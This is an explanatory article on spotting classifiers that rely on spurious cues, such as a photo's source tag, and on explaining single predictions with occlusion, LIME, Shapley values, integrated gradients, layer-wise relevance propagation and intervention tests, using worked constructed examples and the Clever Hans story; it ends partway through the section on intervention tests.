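# Debugging a classifier that is right for the wrong reasons by explaining single predictions

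## How a classifier can be right for the wrong reasons

A classifier is a computer model that assigns an input, such as a photo, an email or an X-ray image, to one of a fixed set of classes. It computes a score for each class, turns the scores into probabilities and outputs the most probable class. Many classifiers are neural networks, which compute their scores through layers of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Nobody writes the rule by hand, so a classifier can choose the correct class because of an irrelevant feature of the input. MIT News' *How to tell if artificial intelligence is working the way we want* gives the example of a model that correctly labels a skin lesion as cancerous because of an unrelated mark that often appears in photos of cancerous tissue. The same model could miss the cancer in a lesion without the mark. A developer can look for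 such faults by explaining single predictions, especially surprising ones, which means working out which part of the input produced the answer and asking whether that part should matter.

### Training and testing

To train a classifier, developers collect examples and label each one with its correct class. A training algorithm repeatedly runs the examples through the model, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the labels, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The algorithm is given no definition of a horse or a tumour. Using any input feature that helps predict the label lowers the error, so the weights shift towards using it.

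*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) says that minimising training error leads machines into "recklessly absorbing all the correlations found in training data". In its example, a network meant to tell cows from camels reduces its error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. The landscape is a spurious cue, a feature that goes with a label in the collected data but has nothing to do with what the label means.

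Developers then test the classifier on examples it did not see in training. They usually split the collected data at random into a training set and a test set. The share of correct answers on the test set is the held-out accuracy. This check catches a model that has only memorised its training examples, since memorised answers do not help with new photos, but it misses a spurious cue that runs through the whole collection.

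### The horse Clever Hans

Researchers use the term "Clever Hans behaviour" for correct answers reached through a spurious cue. The name comes from a horse that became famous in Germany in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out the answers to sums, calendar questions and spelling exercises with his hoof. In 1904 a commission of thirteen people found no trickery by his owner, Wilhelm von Osten. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Pfungst then reported tests that varied what the questioner knew and what the horse could see.

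When the questioner knew which number was on a card, Hans tapped it correctly in 98% of 42 tests. When nobody present knew, he was right in 8% of 49. For addition, Pfungst and von Osten each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so that neither man knew the sum, and Hans gave 3 correct answers in 31 attempts. He gave 29 in 31 once the men knew the result. Sight mattered as well. With large blinders on, Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 tests in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he could not. (Earlier blinders had been too small, and newspapers had reported that Hans managed perfectly well with his eyes covered.)

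The cue was a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without noticing when the taps reached the number they expected. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movement on purpose. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 and stayed bent forward until the fourteenth tap, and Hans answered 14.

At an ordinary exhibition the questioner knew the answer, so Hans would have tapped the same number of times whether he did the arithmetic or watched the questioner's head. More exhibitions of that kind could not have shown which he was doing. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) makes the same criticism of test scores for machines. It describes an image classifier that recognised some horse photos in a public collection, PASCAL VOC 2007, by a source tag in the corner. A source tag is text or a mark that names a photo's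 photographer, agency or place of origin.

### A constructed example with 1,000 photos

An invented example shows how accurate a classifier can be when it relies only on such a cue. Suppose a developer has 500 photos of birds and 500 of horses. Most of the bird photos come from one agency that prints its name in the corner, so 490 of them carry a source tag, while only 10 of the horse photos do. (In the real PASCAL VOC photos, the tag goes with horses.) A rule that ignores the animal and answers "bird" if there is a tag and "horse" if there is none would classify 980 of the 1,000 photos correctly.

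| Group | Photos | Answer of the tag-only rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds with tag | 490 | bird | 100% |
| Birds without tag | 10 | horse | 0% |
| Horses with tag | 10 | bird | 0% |
| Horses without tag | 490 | horse | 100% |

The rule is right on 980 of 1,000 photos, or 98%. Each row of the table is a group of photos that share a class and either all have the cue or all lack it. Average group accuracy, which weights the four groups equally regardless of size, is 50%, no better than random guessing. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, is 0%.

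A second constructed rule looks only at the animal and is right on 95% of the photos in every group, so its average group accuracy and its overall accuracy are both 95%. A developer who ranks the two rules by overall accuracy will pick the first rule, which cannot tell a bird from a horse.

Real collections can be just as lopsided. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, audited a widely used set of about 45,000 real and fake news articles. All the real articles came from a single news agency, whose name appears in 99.2% of them and in 0.04% of the fake ones. No topic label occurs in both classes, so a classifier that saw only the topic field scored perfectly on held-out data. Verma points out that training does not push a classifier to use an article's content if its source is easier to pick up.

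Deleting the obvious giveaways did not help much. Verma removed the topic field, the agency's name and thousands of duplicate articles, but a simple word-based classifier's score on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. The classifier could still recognize the agency's articles by their house style, which was harder to remove than a source tag in a photo because it ran through the whole text.

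### Why held-out data hide the cue

Suppose the developer of the constructed bird-and-horse classifier sets aside a random fifth of the photos for testing. On average, those 200 photos include 98 tagged birds, 98 untagged horses, 2 untagged birds and 2 tagged horses, so the tag-only rule scores 98% again. A test set ten times as large, collected in the same way, would give a more precise estimate of the same figure.

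Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network on a toy task, telling drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task, based on shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three also pass any test on images made the same way. The network had learned to use location, which became clear only when the researchers moved the shapes and its accuracy fell to chance.

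The cue can also affect which model developers choose. They often train several versions and keep the one that does best on a further held-out portion of the data, the validation set. Delzer and Bender (2026) note in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that validation and test sets often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so accuracy stays high throughout and overstates how well the model will do elsewhere. The few contrary examples in the training set may not correct the fault. In the constructed collection, about 8 tagged horses would remain for training, and a large network can memorise those photos and go on using the tag for everything else.

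### Why networks tend to use simple cues

So far the argument shows only that a network *can* use the tag. Networks also tend to rely on features that are easy to extract, which is known as simplicity bias. To test how strong this bias is, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, joined pairs of small images, a handwritten digit and a photo. In one class the digit was always 0 and the photo showed a car; in the other the digit was 1 and the photo showed a truck. Either half was enough, or nearly enough, to identify the class. Four standard kinds of network reached 100% accuracy using the digit alone. Swapping the photos at random did not affect accuracy, while swapping the digits reduced it to chance. One of these networks reached 95.4% when trained on photos alone, so the photos were not too hard to learn from.

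In another experiment, the simple feature could predict the label only 95% of the time, while several more complex features could predict it perfectly. The networks still relied on the simple feature alone and got about 95% of the test examples right, although Shah and colleagues had checked that the same networks reached 100% without the simple feature.

These were artificial datasets, and later work has found the bias less absolute. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the digit-and-photo task and, by treating the top-ranked components of a network as its most important features, finds networks that do use the photo. The effect of the bias also depends on the strength of the cue. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) added a spurious pixel to images of digits and found that the simplicity bias of the standard training algorithm helped when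 the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the more dominant feature, but did harm when the pixel was brighter.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer an account of when a network will move from a simple cue to a more complex feature. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The cost of a rule *p*, in bits, is

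cost(*p*) = *L*(*p*) + *N* × *D*(*p*)

where *L*(*p*) is the length of the rule itself, *N* is the number of training examples and *D*(*p*) is the average number of extra bits per label that the rule's imperfect predictions cost. A simple cue has a small *L* and a larger *D*. With few examples the first term dominates and the simple cue is cheaper. As *N* grows, its mistakes add up, until a longer and more accurate rule pays for itself.

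By this formula, a rule in the constructed example that reads the tag and is right 98% of the time wastes about 0.14 bits per photo, or 141 bits over 1,000 photos. A perfect rule based on the animal wastes none, but its total would be lower only if describing birds and horses took less than 141 bits more than describing a tag, which is very little. With 100,000 photos, the limit would be about 14,000 bits.

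When Marty and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits, the amount of data at which the networks switched features correlated closely with the prediction (0.976). More data did not always help, because networks with enough examples switched from the digit to a complicated set of watermarks when the watermarks predicted the label better.

### Why a surprising error is informative

For a tagged bird in the constructed collection, the tag and the animal both point to "bird", so a correct answer doesn't show which one the classifier used. Hans's correct answers were similarly ambiguous when the questioner knew the sum. For a tagged horse, the tag and the animal point to different labels, so if the classifier answers "bird", it has followed the tag rather than the animal.

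Of the two constructed rules, the tag-only rule labels every tagged horse "bird", while the rule based on the animal does so for 5% of them. This error is therefore 20 times as likely under the tag-only rule. On tagged birds, the two rules answer "bird" 100% and 95% of the time, a ratio of 1.05, so a single correct answer barely helps to tell them apart. A correctly labelled tagged horse is also informative, because it rules out sole reliance on the tag, but people rarely look for explanations of correct answers.

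*UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding spurious cues in text classifiers, uses the same logic. It selects examples that contain the cue but whose correct label contradicts it, because a classifier that relies on the cue will still tend to give them the cue's label. It then compares how often the classifier gives that label to these examples and to examples without the cue. For the constructed photos, that means comparing how often the classifier calls tagged and untagged horses "bird".

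*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports a real experiment with much the same structure. The researchers put a small patch on a growing share of the dog photos in a training set and trained a new network each time. As the share rose, accuracy fell on ships with the patch and on dogs without it. These correspond to the tagged horses and the untagged birds, the only photos in which the tag, or its absence, suggests the wrong class.

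The classifier's confidence is a poor guide to such errors. Shah and colleagues found that a network relying on a simple feature stays highly confident even when several complex features contradict it. The classifier may well label a tagged horse "bird" with a probability close to 1.

Sometimes an apparent error is due to a wrong label, and the classifier is right. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured how often this happens, using a careful human relabelling of 50,000 test photos from ImageNet, a standard image collection. The original label was wrong for 11.1% of all the photos, 28% of those that one common network misclassified, and 61% of those that all 66 classifiers in the comparison got wrong. Another 26% of that last group had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, so more than one answer was defensible. A developer should therefore look at the photo before suspecting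 the tag. It may show a bird sitting on a horse's back, or a bird mislabelled as "horse".

Data-entry errors in single training examples may also cause seemingly irrational predictions, according to MIT News. A few photos of tagged horses mislabelled "bird" could teach a network to repeat the mistake on similar photos.

Even when a photo is clear and correctly labeled, the tag may not be the cause of a wrong prediction. If the agency's bird photos also tend to have a lot of blue sky, the classifier could call a tagged photo of a horse on a hilltop "bird" because of the sky. The wrong prediction alone doesn't show which part of the photo produced it.

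## Explaining a single surprising prediction

When a classifier labels a photo of a tagged horse "bird", its developer needs to know how much the tag, the sky and the animal each contributed. An attribution gives each part of the input a number. A positive number means that the part raised the score of the class in question, and a negative number means that the part lowered it. A heatmap shows these numbers as colours over the photo.

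### A score small enough to work out by hand

Suppose the constructed bird-and-horse classifier computes a single score, *s*, from three features, each of which is 1 if the photo shows it and 0 if not:

*s* = −2 + 4 × tag + 1.5 × feathers − 1.5 × mane

A positive score s means "bird" and a negative one "horse". The formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the score into a probability of "bird".

The tagged horse has a tag and a mane but no feathers, so it scores −2 + 4 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the probability of "bird" is 0.62. Without the tag, the same horse would score −3.5 and the probability would be 0.03.

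The animal does affect this classifier's score. Replacing a mane with feathers raises the score by 3, but adding a tag raises it by 4, so the tag determines the label whenever the two conflict. For example, an untagged bird scores −0.5, so the classifier labels it "horse". If every bird photo shows feathers and every horse photo shows a mane, the classifier gives all 1,000 photos the same labels as the tag-only rule.

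### Why the reference matters

The simplest way to explain the score of 0.5 is to read the contributions off the formula: +4 for the tag, −1.5 for the mane and 0 for the feathers. This compares the photo with a reference, an imaginary photo in which all three features are 0. The reference scores −2, and the contributions add up to 2.5, the difference between the two scores.

A developer could also compare the horse with the average photo. Half of the 1,000 constructed photos have a tag, half show feathers and half show a mane, so the average value of each feature is 0.5 and the average score is 0. Each feature's contribution is then its weight times the difference you get from its value minus the average value. For the tag, this is 4 × (1 − 0.5) = 2.

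| | Tagged horse, all-zero reference | Tagged horse, average reference | Tagged bird, average reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | +4 | +2 | +2 |
| Feathers | 0 | −0.75 | +0.75 |
| Mane | −1.5 | −0.75 | +0.75 |
| Sum of contributions | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Score of the reference | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Score of the photo | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

Both explanations of the horse are correct, but they compare it with different references. The missing feathers contribute nothing relative to the all-zero reference, but they count as evidence for "horse" relative to the average photo, because half the photos have feathers. A badly chosen reference can hide the fault completely. For example, if the developer compared the horse with another tagged photo, the tag's contribution would be 4 × (1 − 1) = 0.

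Sarpong and Commey (2026) give an even smaller example in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods. A model multiplies two features, both equal to 1. The standard methods split the credit equally if the reference is (0, 0), but give it all to the second feature if the reference is (1, 0), because only that feature then differs from the reference. Sarpong and Commey conclude that a heatmap means little unless its author states the reference.

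Explaining a correct prediction can also reveal the fault, as in the last column of the table. The tag supplies 2 of the tagged bird's 3.5 points, more than the feathers and the missing mane together. Without the tag, the bird would score −0.5 and the classifier would label it a "horse".

The inputs to a real image network are pixels, not a single input called "tag". The effect of one pixel depends on many others, so we can't read each pixel's contribution directly from a formula. The methods below estimate these contributions.

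### Covering part of the photo

Occlusion requires only the ability to run the classifier. The developer covers a small square of the photo, runs the classifier again, notes how far the score has fallen, and repeats this with the square in every position. The contribution of a patch *P* of photo *x* is

contribution(*P*) = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with *P* covered)

where *f* is the score of the chosen class. The output is a heatmap of these differences. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used a grey square in this way to find out whether a network was really locating the object or only using its surroundings.

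The size of the square affects the result. *Grad-CAM* (2016) tested squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and chose 35 as a good compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. A square that is too small leaves most of a source tag's letters legible, while one that is too large may also cover part of the animal.

The square can also distort the classifier's score because it adds a new shape to the photo. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant that fills the square with random pixels, which lowers the risk of adding something the network recognises. However, a photo with either filling looks unlike the training photos, so its score may drop partly because the network was not trained on damaged images.

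Occlusion typically fails when either of two cues is enough to produce the same effect. Suppose the agency in the constructed example also puts a coloured border around its photos, and the classifier adds 4 to the "bird" score if it finds the tag, the border or both. Covering only one of them leaves the score unchanged, so each gets a contribution of 0 although together they supply 4 points. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) reports the same problem in text. A procedure that removed one word at a time was poor at finding the words that mattered to a decision tree, because removing a single word often had no effect.

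### Fitting a simple model around one photo

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a method called LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which covers many parts at once in random combinations. It too needs only the classifier's outputs. For a photo it works as follows:

1. Divide the photo into super-pixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. One patch might contain the tag and another a piece of the mane.
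2. Make many copies of the photo, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability of the chosen class.
4. Weight each copy by how close it is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the patches left visible, using only a few patches.

In symbols, the linear model *g* minimises

Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))², with π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / σ²)

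Here *z* is a copy, *z*′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which patches are visible in it, *f*(*z*) is the classifier's probability, *D* is a measure of distance, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. LIME outputs a coefficient for each selected patch. It replaces a complicated classifier with a simple one that only has to be right near a single photo.

The score is already linear, so fitting it this way for the constructed tagged horse would give +4 for the tag and −1.5 for the mane. The feathers would get no coefficient, because LIME only removes things that are in the photo and cannot measure the effect of something missing.

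A classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% held-out accuracy. When Ribeiro and colleagues explained one of its predictions, the important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class.

Ribeiro and colleagues also describe cases where LIME fails. If a classifier labels every sepia-toned photo "retro", no combination of visible and hidden patches will explain why, because every patch is sepia. A linear model may also fit badly if the classifier's behaviour is complicated even for images similar to the photo. The developer can check for this by measuring how well the linear model predicts the classifier's outputs on the altered copies. Since the copies are altered at random, a second run may give somewhat different coefficients,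 particularly if there are few copies.

### Shapley values

Occlusion missed the constructed tag and border because it tested each only while the other was present. Shapley values, introduced in 1953 to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members, avoid this problem by averaging each feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added. Whichever of the tag and border is added first contributes 4 and the other contributes nothing, so each averages 2 over the two orders.

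For *d* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! × (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other features, |*S*| is the number of features in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the score when only those features are present. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

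*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gives a reason to prefer this formula. Once *v* is fixed, only Shapley values meet three conditions: the contributions add up to the score, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's contribution doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to the score in every combination. For a linear score with independent features, the formula reduces to the feature's weight times its difference from the average, as in the average-reference columns of the table above.

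The exact calculation needs a score for every possible set of features. With 20 super-pixels there are about a million sets, and with 50 about 10¹⁵. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes the usual ways round this, which include sampling some of the combinations and using shortcuts designed for one kind of model. Another of them, KernelSHAP, turns out to be a version of LIME. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's linear fit produces Shapley values if each copy with *k* visible patches out of *d* gets the weight

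(*d* − 1) / [C(*d*, *k*) × *k* × (*d* − *k*)]

where C(*d*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* patches from *d*, and if the fit has no penalty for using many patches. LIME's own weights were chosen by rule of thumb, so its coefficients need not add up to the score.

Defining "present" and "absent" is harder. A network needs a value for every pixel, so something has to replace an absent feature. One option is to use values from other photos, regardless of the remaining features. The other is to average only over photos that match the features already present.

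The choice can determine whether the explanation blames a tag that the classifier ignores. Take a second constructed classifier whose score is 3 × feathers − 3 × mane, so the tag has no effect. Under the first option, the tag's contribution on the tagged horse is 0, as it should be. Under the second, knowing only that a photo has a tag raises the expected score from 0 to 2.88, because 490 of the 500 tagged photos show birds. Once the feathers or the mane are known, the tag adds nothing. The tag comes first in a third of the orders, so its Shapley value is 2.88 / 3 = 0.96.

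Sarpong and Commey consider the first option the natural one for debugging, because it shows how changing a feature affects the model's output. But it also creates combinations that were absent from the training data, such as a bird with a mane. They report that researchers disagree about which option is worse, and ask anyone who publishes Shapley values to say which kind they computed.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

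The methods so far use only the classifier's inputs and outputs. A developer with access to the network can also use its gradient, which measures how quickly the score changes when one pixel changes slightly. One backward pass through the layers, like those used in training, gives this value for every pixel at once. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used these values to map which pixels in a given image most affect the score for a given class.

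A gradient shows what the score is sensitive to, which can differ from what produced it. In the constructed formula, the gradient for the tag is 4 on every photo, even an untagged photo of a horse, where the tag adds nothing to the score. Multiplying the gradient by the feature's value fixes this, because the value is 0 when there is no tag.

A gradient can also be tiny where the classifier is most confident. The tagged bird has a probability of 0.97, which is on the flat upper part of the probability curve. The gradient of that probability with respect to the tag is 4 × 0.97 × 0.03, or about 0.1. Yet removing the tag would cut the probability from 0.97 to 0.38.

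Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to deal with flat regions. The method starts from a reference image *x*′, moves in a straight line to the actual photo *x* and averages the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the image changes gradually from the reference into the photo. For the constructed tagged bird and the all-zero reference, the tag contributes 0.62 to the probability and the feathers contribute 0.23. These add up to 0.85, the difference between the bird's probability of 0.97 and the reference's 0.12.

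For any photo, the contributions add up to the difference in outputs. This property, known as completeness, gives the developer a way to check the calculation. A computer approximates the integral with a sum, usually over 20 to 300 steps according to Sundararajan and colleagues. If the contributions do not roughly add up to the difference in outputs, the sum needs more steps.

Sundararajan and colleagues used a black image as the reference for photos because it contains no objects. But a pixel that is already black has *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ = 0, so the formula gives it no contribution, however much it matters. If an agency prints its name in pure black, the letters would stay dark on the heatmap and only the pixels around them could light up. Sarpong and Commey call the black reference "almost always wrong" for images and prefer a blurred or average one, which seems sounder advice for a developer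 looking for source tags.

Even so, the method found real faults. In a network that sorted questions by the kind of answer they needed, it showed that the word "charles" pushed questions towards "yes or no". In a chemistry network, it assigned identical contributions to several atoms in a molecule although they were bonded to different neighbours. Sundararajan and colleagues traced this to a design error that kept the network from properly combining information about atoms and pairs of atoms.

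Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even when they use the same reference. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers. For the input (1, 3) and the reference (0, 0), the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the straight path from the reference to the input. Shapley values give each number half, because the output stays at 0 until both have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues say it seems "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer.

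### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation also works backwards through the network, but it passes down shares of the score instead of gradients. It starts with the whole score at the output. Each unit, or neuron, then divides the amount it has received among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to how much each of them contributed. This continues layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. Lapuschkin and colleagues write the rule as

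*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) × *R*ⱼ

where *R*ⱼ is the amount, or relevance, that neuron *j* has received and *z*ᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron *i* to neuron *j*, usually its activation times the connecting weight. The sum over *k* covers all the neurons that feed into *j*. If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2.

No relevance is lost in the division, so each layer's relevances add up to the same total, and the pixels' relevances add up to the score. This is the conservation rule. A developer can therefore add up the relevance within a region, such as the corner with the tag, and compare it with the score for the whole photo.

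Different versions of the division rule produce different heatmaps. On the constructed tagged horse, the inputs contribute 4 and −1.5, which sum to 2.5 if the constant −2 is left out. Dividing the score of 0.5 in proportion gives the tag 0.8 and the mane −0.3. A common alternative counts only positive contributions, so the tag gets the full 0.5 and the mane gets 0, which hides the evidence for "horse". In the proportional version, the shares become enormous when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because the denominator is then close to zero. Developers often add a small constant to the denominator to prevent this.

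Lapuschkin and colleagues used the method on the real PASCAL VOC horse photos, where the source tag pushes the label towards "horse". They compared a deep neural network with an older type of classifier based on Fisher vectors, which summarise small image patches statistically. Both reached excellent test accuracy. On one photo, the neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider, while the other classifier's heatmap was concentrated on the tag in the lower left corner.

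The heatmap can also depend on details of the network that don't affect the prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues built two small networks that compute the same function but receive different relevance values for the same input. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) accepts this as a failing of the method, but Sarpong and Commey say that the standard rules avoid it in particular families of networks. Given the counterexample, a developer still cannot assume that an unfamiliar network avoids the problem.

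### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is an altered photo instead of a set of numbers. As Delzer and Bender describe it, the method makes the smallest change to the input that would flip the classifier's decision, and the developer compares the two versions. Formally, it looks for

the *x*\* with the smallest distance *D*(*x*, *x*\*) for which label(*x*\*) ≠ label(*x*)

The constructed tagged horse has three possible single-feature changes. Either removing the mane or adding feathers raises the score to 2, so the label stays "bird". Removing the tag lowers the score to −3.5 and changes the label to "horse". The explanation is therefore the same horse without its tag. Removing the tag is also the only single change that flips the tagged bird's label.

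The search is much harder with real photos, because the smallest change to the pixels that flips the label may mean nothing to a person. Carefully designed alterations that are almost invisible can change a network's label. Many counterfactual methods therefore use a second network that generates realistic images, and look for a small change among those. The developer then has to trust the second network as well. If its training images included few horses without a tag, it may be unable to draw one, or may change the background at the same time. Several different small changes may also flip the label, but the method shows only one.

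### Which methods are in use

Sarpong and Commey match the methods to different kinds of data, based on a literature search that ended in April 2025. For tables of numbers they favour Shapley values, especially a version that computes them exactly for decision trees. For text classifiers they list LIME, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. The last two are also used for image networks, as is Grad-CAM, which needs less computation and uses the output of one of the network's last layers. That layer produces a set of coarse grids, each showing where a certain pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score, adds the grids together and sets negative values to zero. The resulting heatmap is blurry and shows no evidence against the class.

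More recent papers still rely on the older methods. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) uses Shapley values, and Delzer and Bender (2026) look for spurious cues with layer-wise relevance propagation, both in single photos and in clusters of heatmaps.

Two explanation methods often produce different heatmaps for the same photo. Sarpong and Commey advise developers to check first that both methods explain the same score, divide the photo into parts of the same size and use comparable references. If the methods differ on any of these, the heatmaps may disagree for reasons unrelated to the classifier.

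### Explaining both the predicted and the true class

In most real classifiers, each class has its own score and so its own heatmap. When a classifier makes a surprising error, a developer should look at the heatmaps for both the predicted class and the true class.

Splitting the constructed score in two shows why. Let the "bird" score be −1 + 3 × tag + 1.5 × feathers and the "horse" score be 1 − tag + 1.5 × mane. Subtracting the "horse" score from the "bird" score gives the original formula, so the predictions stay the same. The tagged horse scores 2 for "bird" and 1.5 for "horse".

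Against an all-zero reference, the "bird" explanation contains only the tag, at +3. The "horse" explanation shows +1.5 for the mane and −1 for the tag. So the classifier did detect the mane, and the tag contributed to the error by both raising the "bird" score and lowering the "horse" score. A developer who saw only the "bird" explanation might think that the classifier had missed the animal entirely. If the mane had contributed nothing, removing the tag's influence would not be enough, and the classifier would also have to learn what a horse looks like.

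Delzer and Bender trained a classifier to tell smiling from unsmiling faces in photos with a watermark, which was usually bolder on the smiling ones. In one photo of an unsmiling person with a bold watermark, the heatmap for "not smiling" showed that the classifier counted the mouth, the right feature, as evidence for that class and the watermark as evidence against it.

The extra maps sometimes show that an error is reasonable. Ribeiro and colleagues explained the top three classes for a photo that Google's Inception network labelled "electric guitar" with a probability of 0.32, ahead of "acoustic guitar" at 0.24 and "Labrador" at 0.21. The guitar was acoustic, but the explanation for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard, which both kinds have. In other cases, the second class suggests that something is wrong. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures*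 (2017) reports occlusion tests that mapped the most likely class as different regions of a photo were hidden. In one photo, the network confused an Afghan hound with an ice lolly.

### What a heatmap shows

A heatmap shows where in the photo the contributions come from, but not which property of that place matters. If the corner with the tag is highlighted, the classifier may be responding to the agency's name, to the presence of any text, or to a patch of high contrast, and each would need a different repair. The problem is worse when properties overlap. Delzer and Bender point out that a background texture and a colour cast can cover the same pixels, so a heatmap cannot separate them.

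The colours can also mislead, because some software displays only the size of each contribution and drops its sign. In the constructed example of the tagged horse, the tag and the mane would then both look important, and readers couldn't tell that the mane was evidence for "horse". Other programs smooth the map or cut off its extreme values, so Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report such steps.

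A feature's contribution also need not equal the change in score from removing that feature. Against the average reference, the constructed tag contributes 2 points to the horse's score, but removing the tag lowers the score by 4. The 2 points are measured relative to a photo with half a tag, which does not exist. Sarpong and Commey warn against treating attributions as causal effects without further assumptions, and say that published papers have done so.

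On a real photo, the bright corner of a heatmap usually covers more than the tag's letters. If the tag is printed over blue sky, for example, a coarse heatmap will highlight both. To find out which one made the classifier predict "bird", the developer has to change the tag and leave the sky as it is.

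## Testing whether the suspected cue drives the prediction

In an intervention test, the developer adds or removes the suspected cue, leaves the rest of the input alone and checks whether the prediction changes. Pfungst tested the horse Clever Hans this way by staying bent forward after Hans had reached the correct number of taps.

### The source tag in PASCAL VOC 2007

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a set of 9,963 photos, labeled with 20 classes of object, that researchers used for years to compare classifiers. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) was the first paper to report the source tag in the dataset's horse photos, which the researchers found by comparing the older Fisher vector classifier with the neural network. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied the case further in 2019.

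Both papers measure performance by average precision, which depends on how the classifier ranks the test photos by their score for a class. For "horse", it is 100% if every photo with a horse ranks above every photo without one. Averaged over the 20 classes, the network scored 72.12% and the older Fisher vector classifier 59.99%. The gap was much wider for birds (80.77% against 45.90%) but very small for horses (81.60% against 80.45%). From these figures, the older classifier seemed to recognise horses about as well as the network.

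The Fisher vector classifier's average heatmap over many horse photos was also bright in the lower left corner, so its focus there was not limited to a single photo. The network's average heatmap was brightest around the middle. Looking through the collection, the researchers found similar tags at the bottom or bottom left of about 20% of the horse photos, which nobody had noticed in almost a decade.

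Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of a horse photo, and the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. The bright patch in the corner of the heatmap disappeared, while the rest stayed the same. The researchers also pasted the tag into a picture of a sports car on a green meadow. The classifier had correctly not labelled the original picture "horse", but it did after they added the tag. Removing the tag from a horse photo had virtually no effect on the network's prediction or its heatmap.

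These edits are strong evidence that the tag could decide the label. But the tag can't account for the whole score on horses, because four-fifths of the horse photos didn't have it. Many horse photos came from riding tournaments, and Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the classifier also used the hurdles. *Analyzing Machine Learning Classifiers and Datasets*, a guide to the heatmap-browsing program ViRelAy, examines the same classifier and finds several clusters of horse photos, each with a different copyright notice, so a developer would have to test each notice.

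Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons why only one of the classifiers relied on the tag. The Fisher vector method divides each photo into areas and computes separate features for each, so a mark that always appears in the same corner is easy to pick out. The network had learned from ImageNet, a larger and more varied collection that includes zebras and sorrel horses, before training on PASCAL VOC photos.

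Some cues, such as the water below a boat, are too large to cut out neatly. The Fisher vector classifier seemed to recognise boats by that water, so the researchers gave it and the network a photo of a shipwreck on land. The Fisher vector classifier labelled the photo "aeroplane", while the network still used the outline of the wreck as evidence for "boat". One unusual photo is weaker evidence than a comparison between a photo and its edited copy, because a shipwreck on land differs from an ordinary boat in more than the missing water.

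### Designing an intervention test

The constructed classifier shows what a developer would see after editing one photo from each group:

| Photo | Edit | Score before | Score after | Change of label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged horse | Remove tag | 0.5 | −3.5 | bird to horse |
| Untagged horse | Add tag | −3.5 | 0.5 | horse to bird |
| Tagged bird | Remove tag | 3.5 | −0.5 | bird to horse |
| Untagged bird | Add tag | −0.5 | 3.5 | horse to bird |

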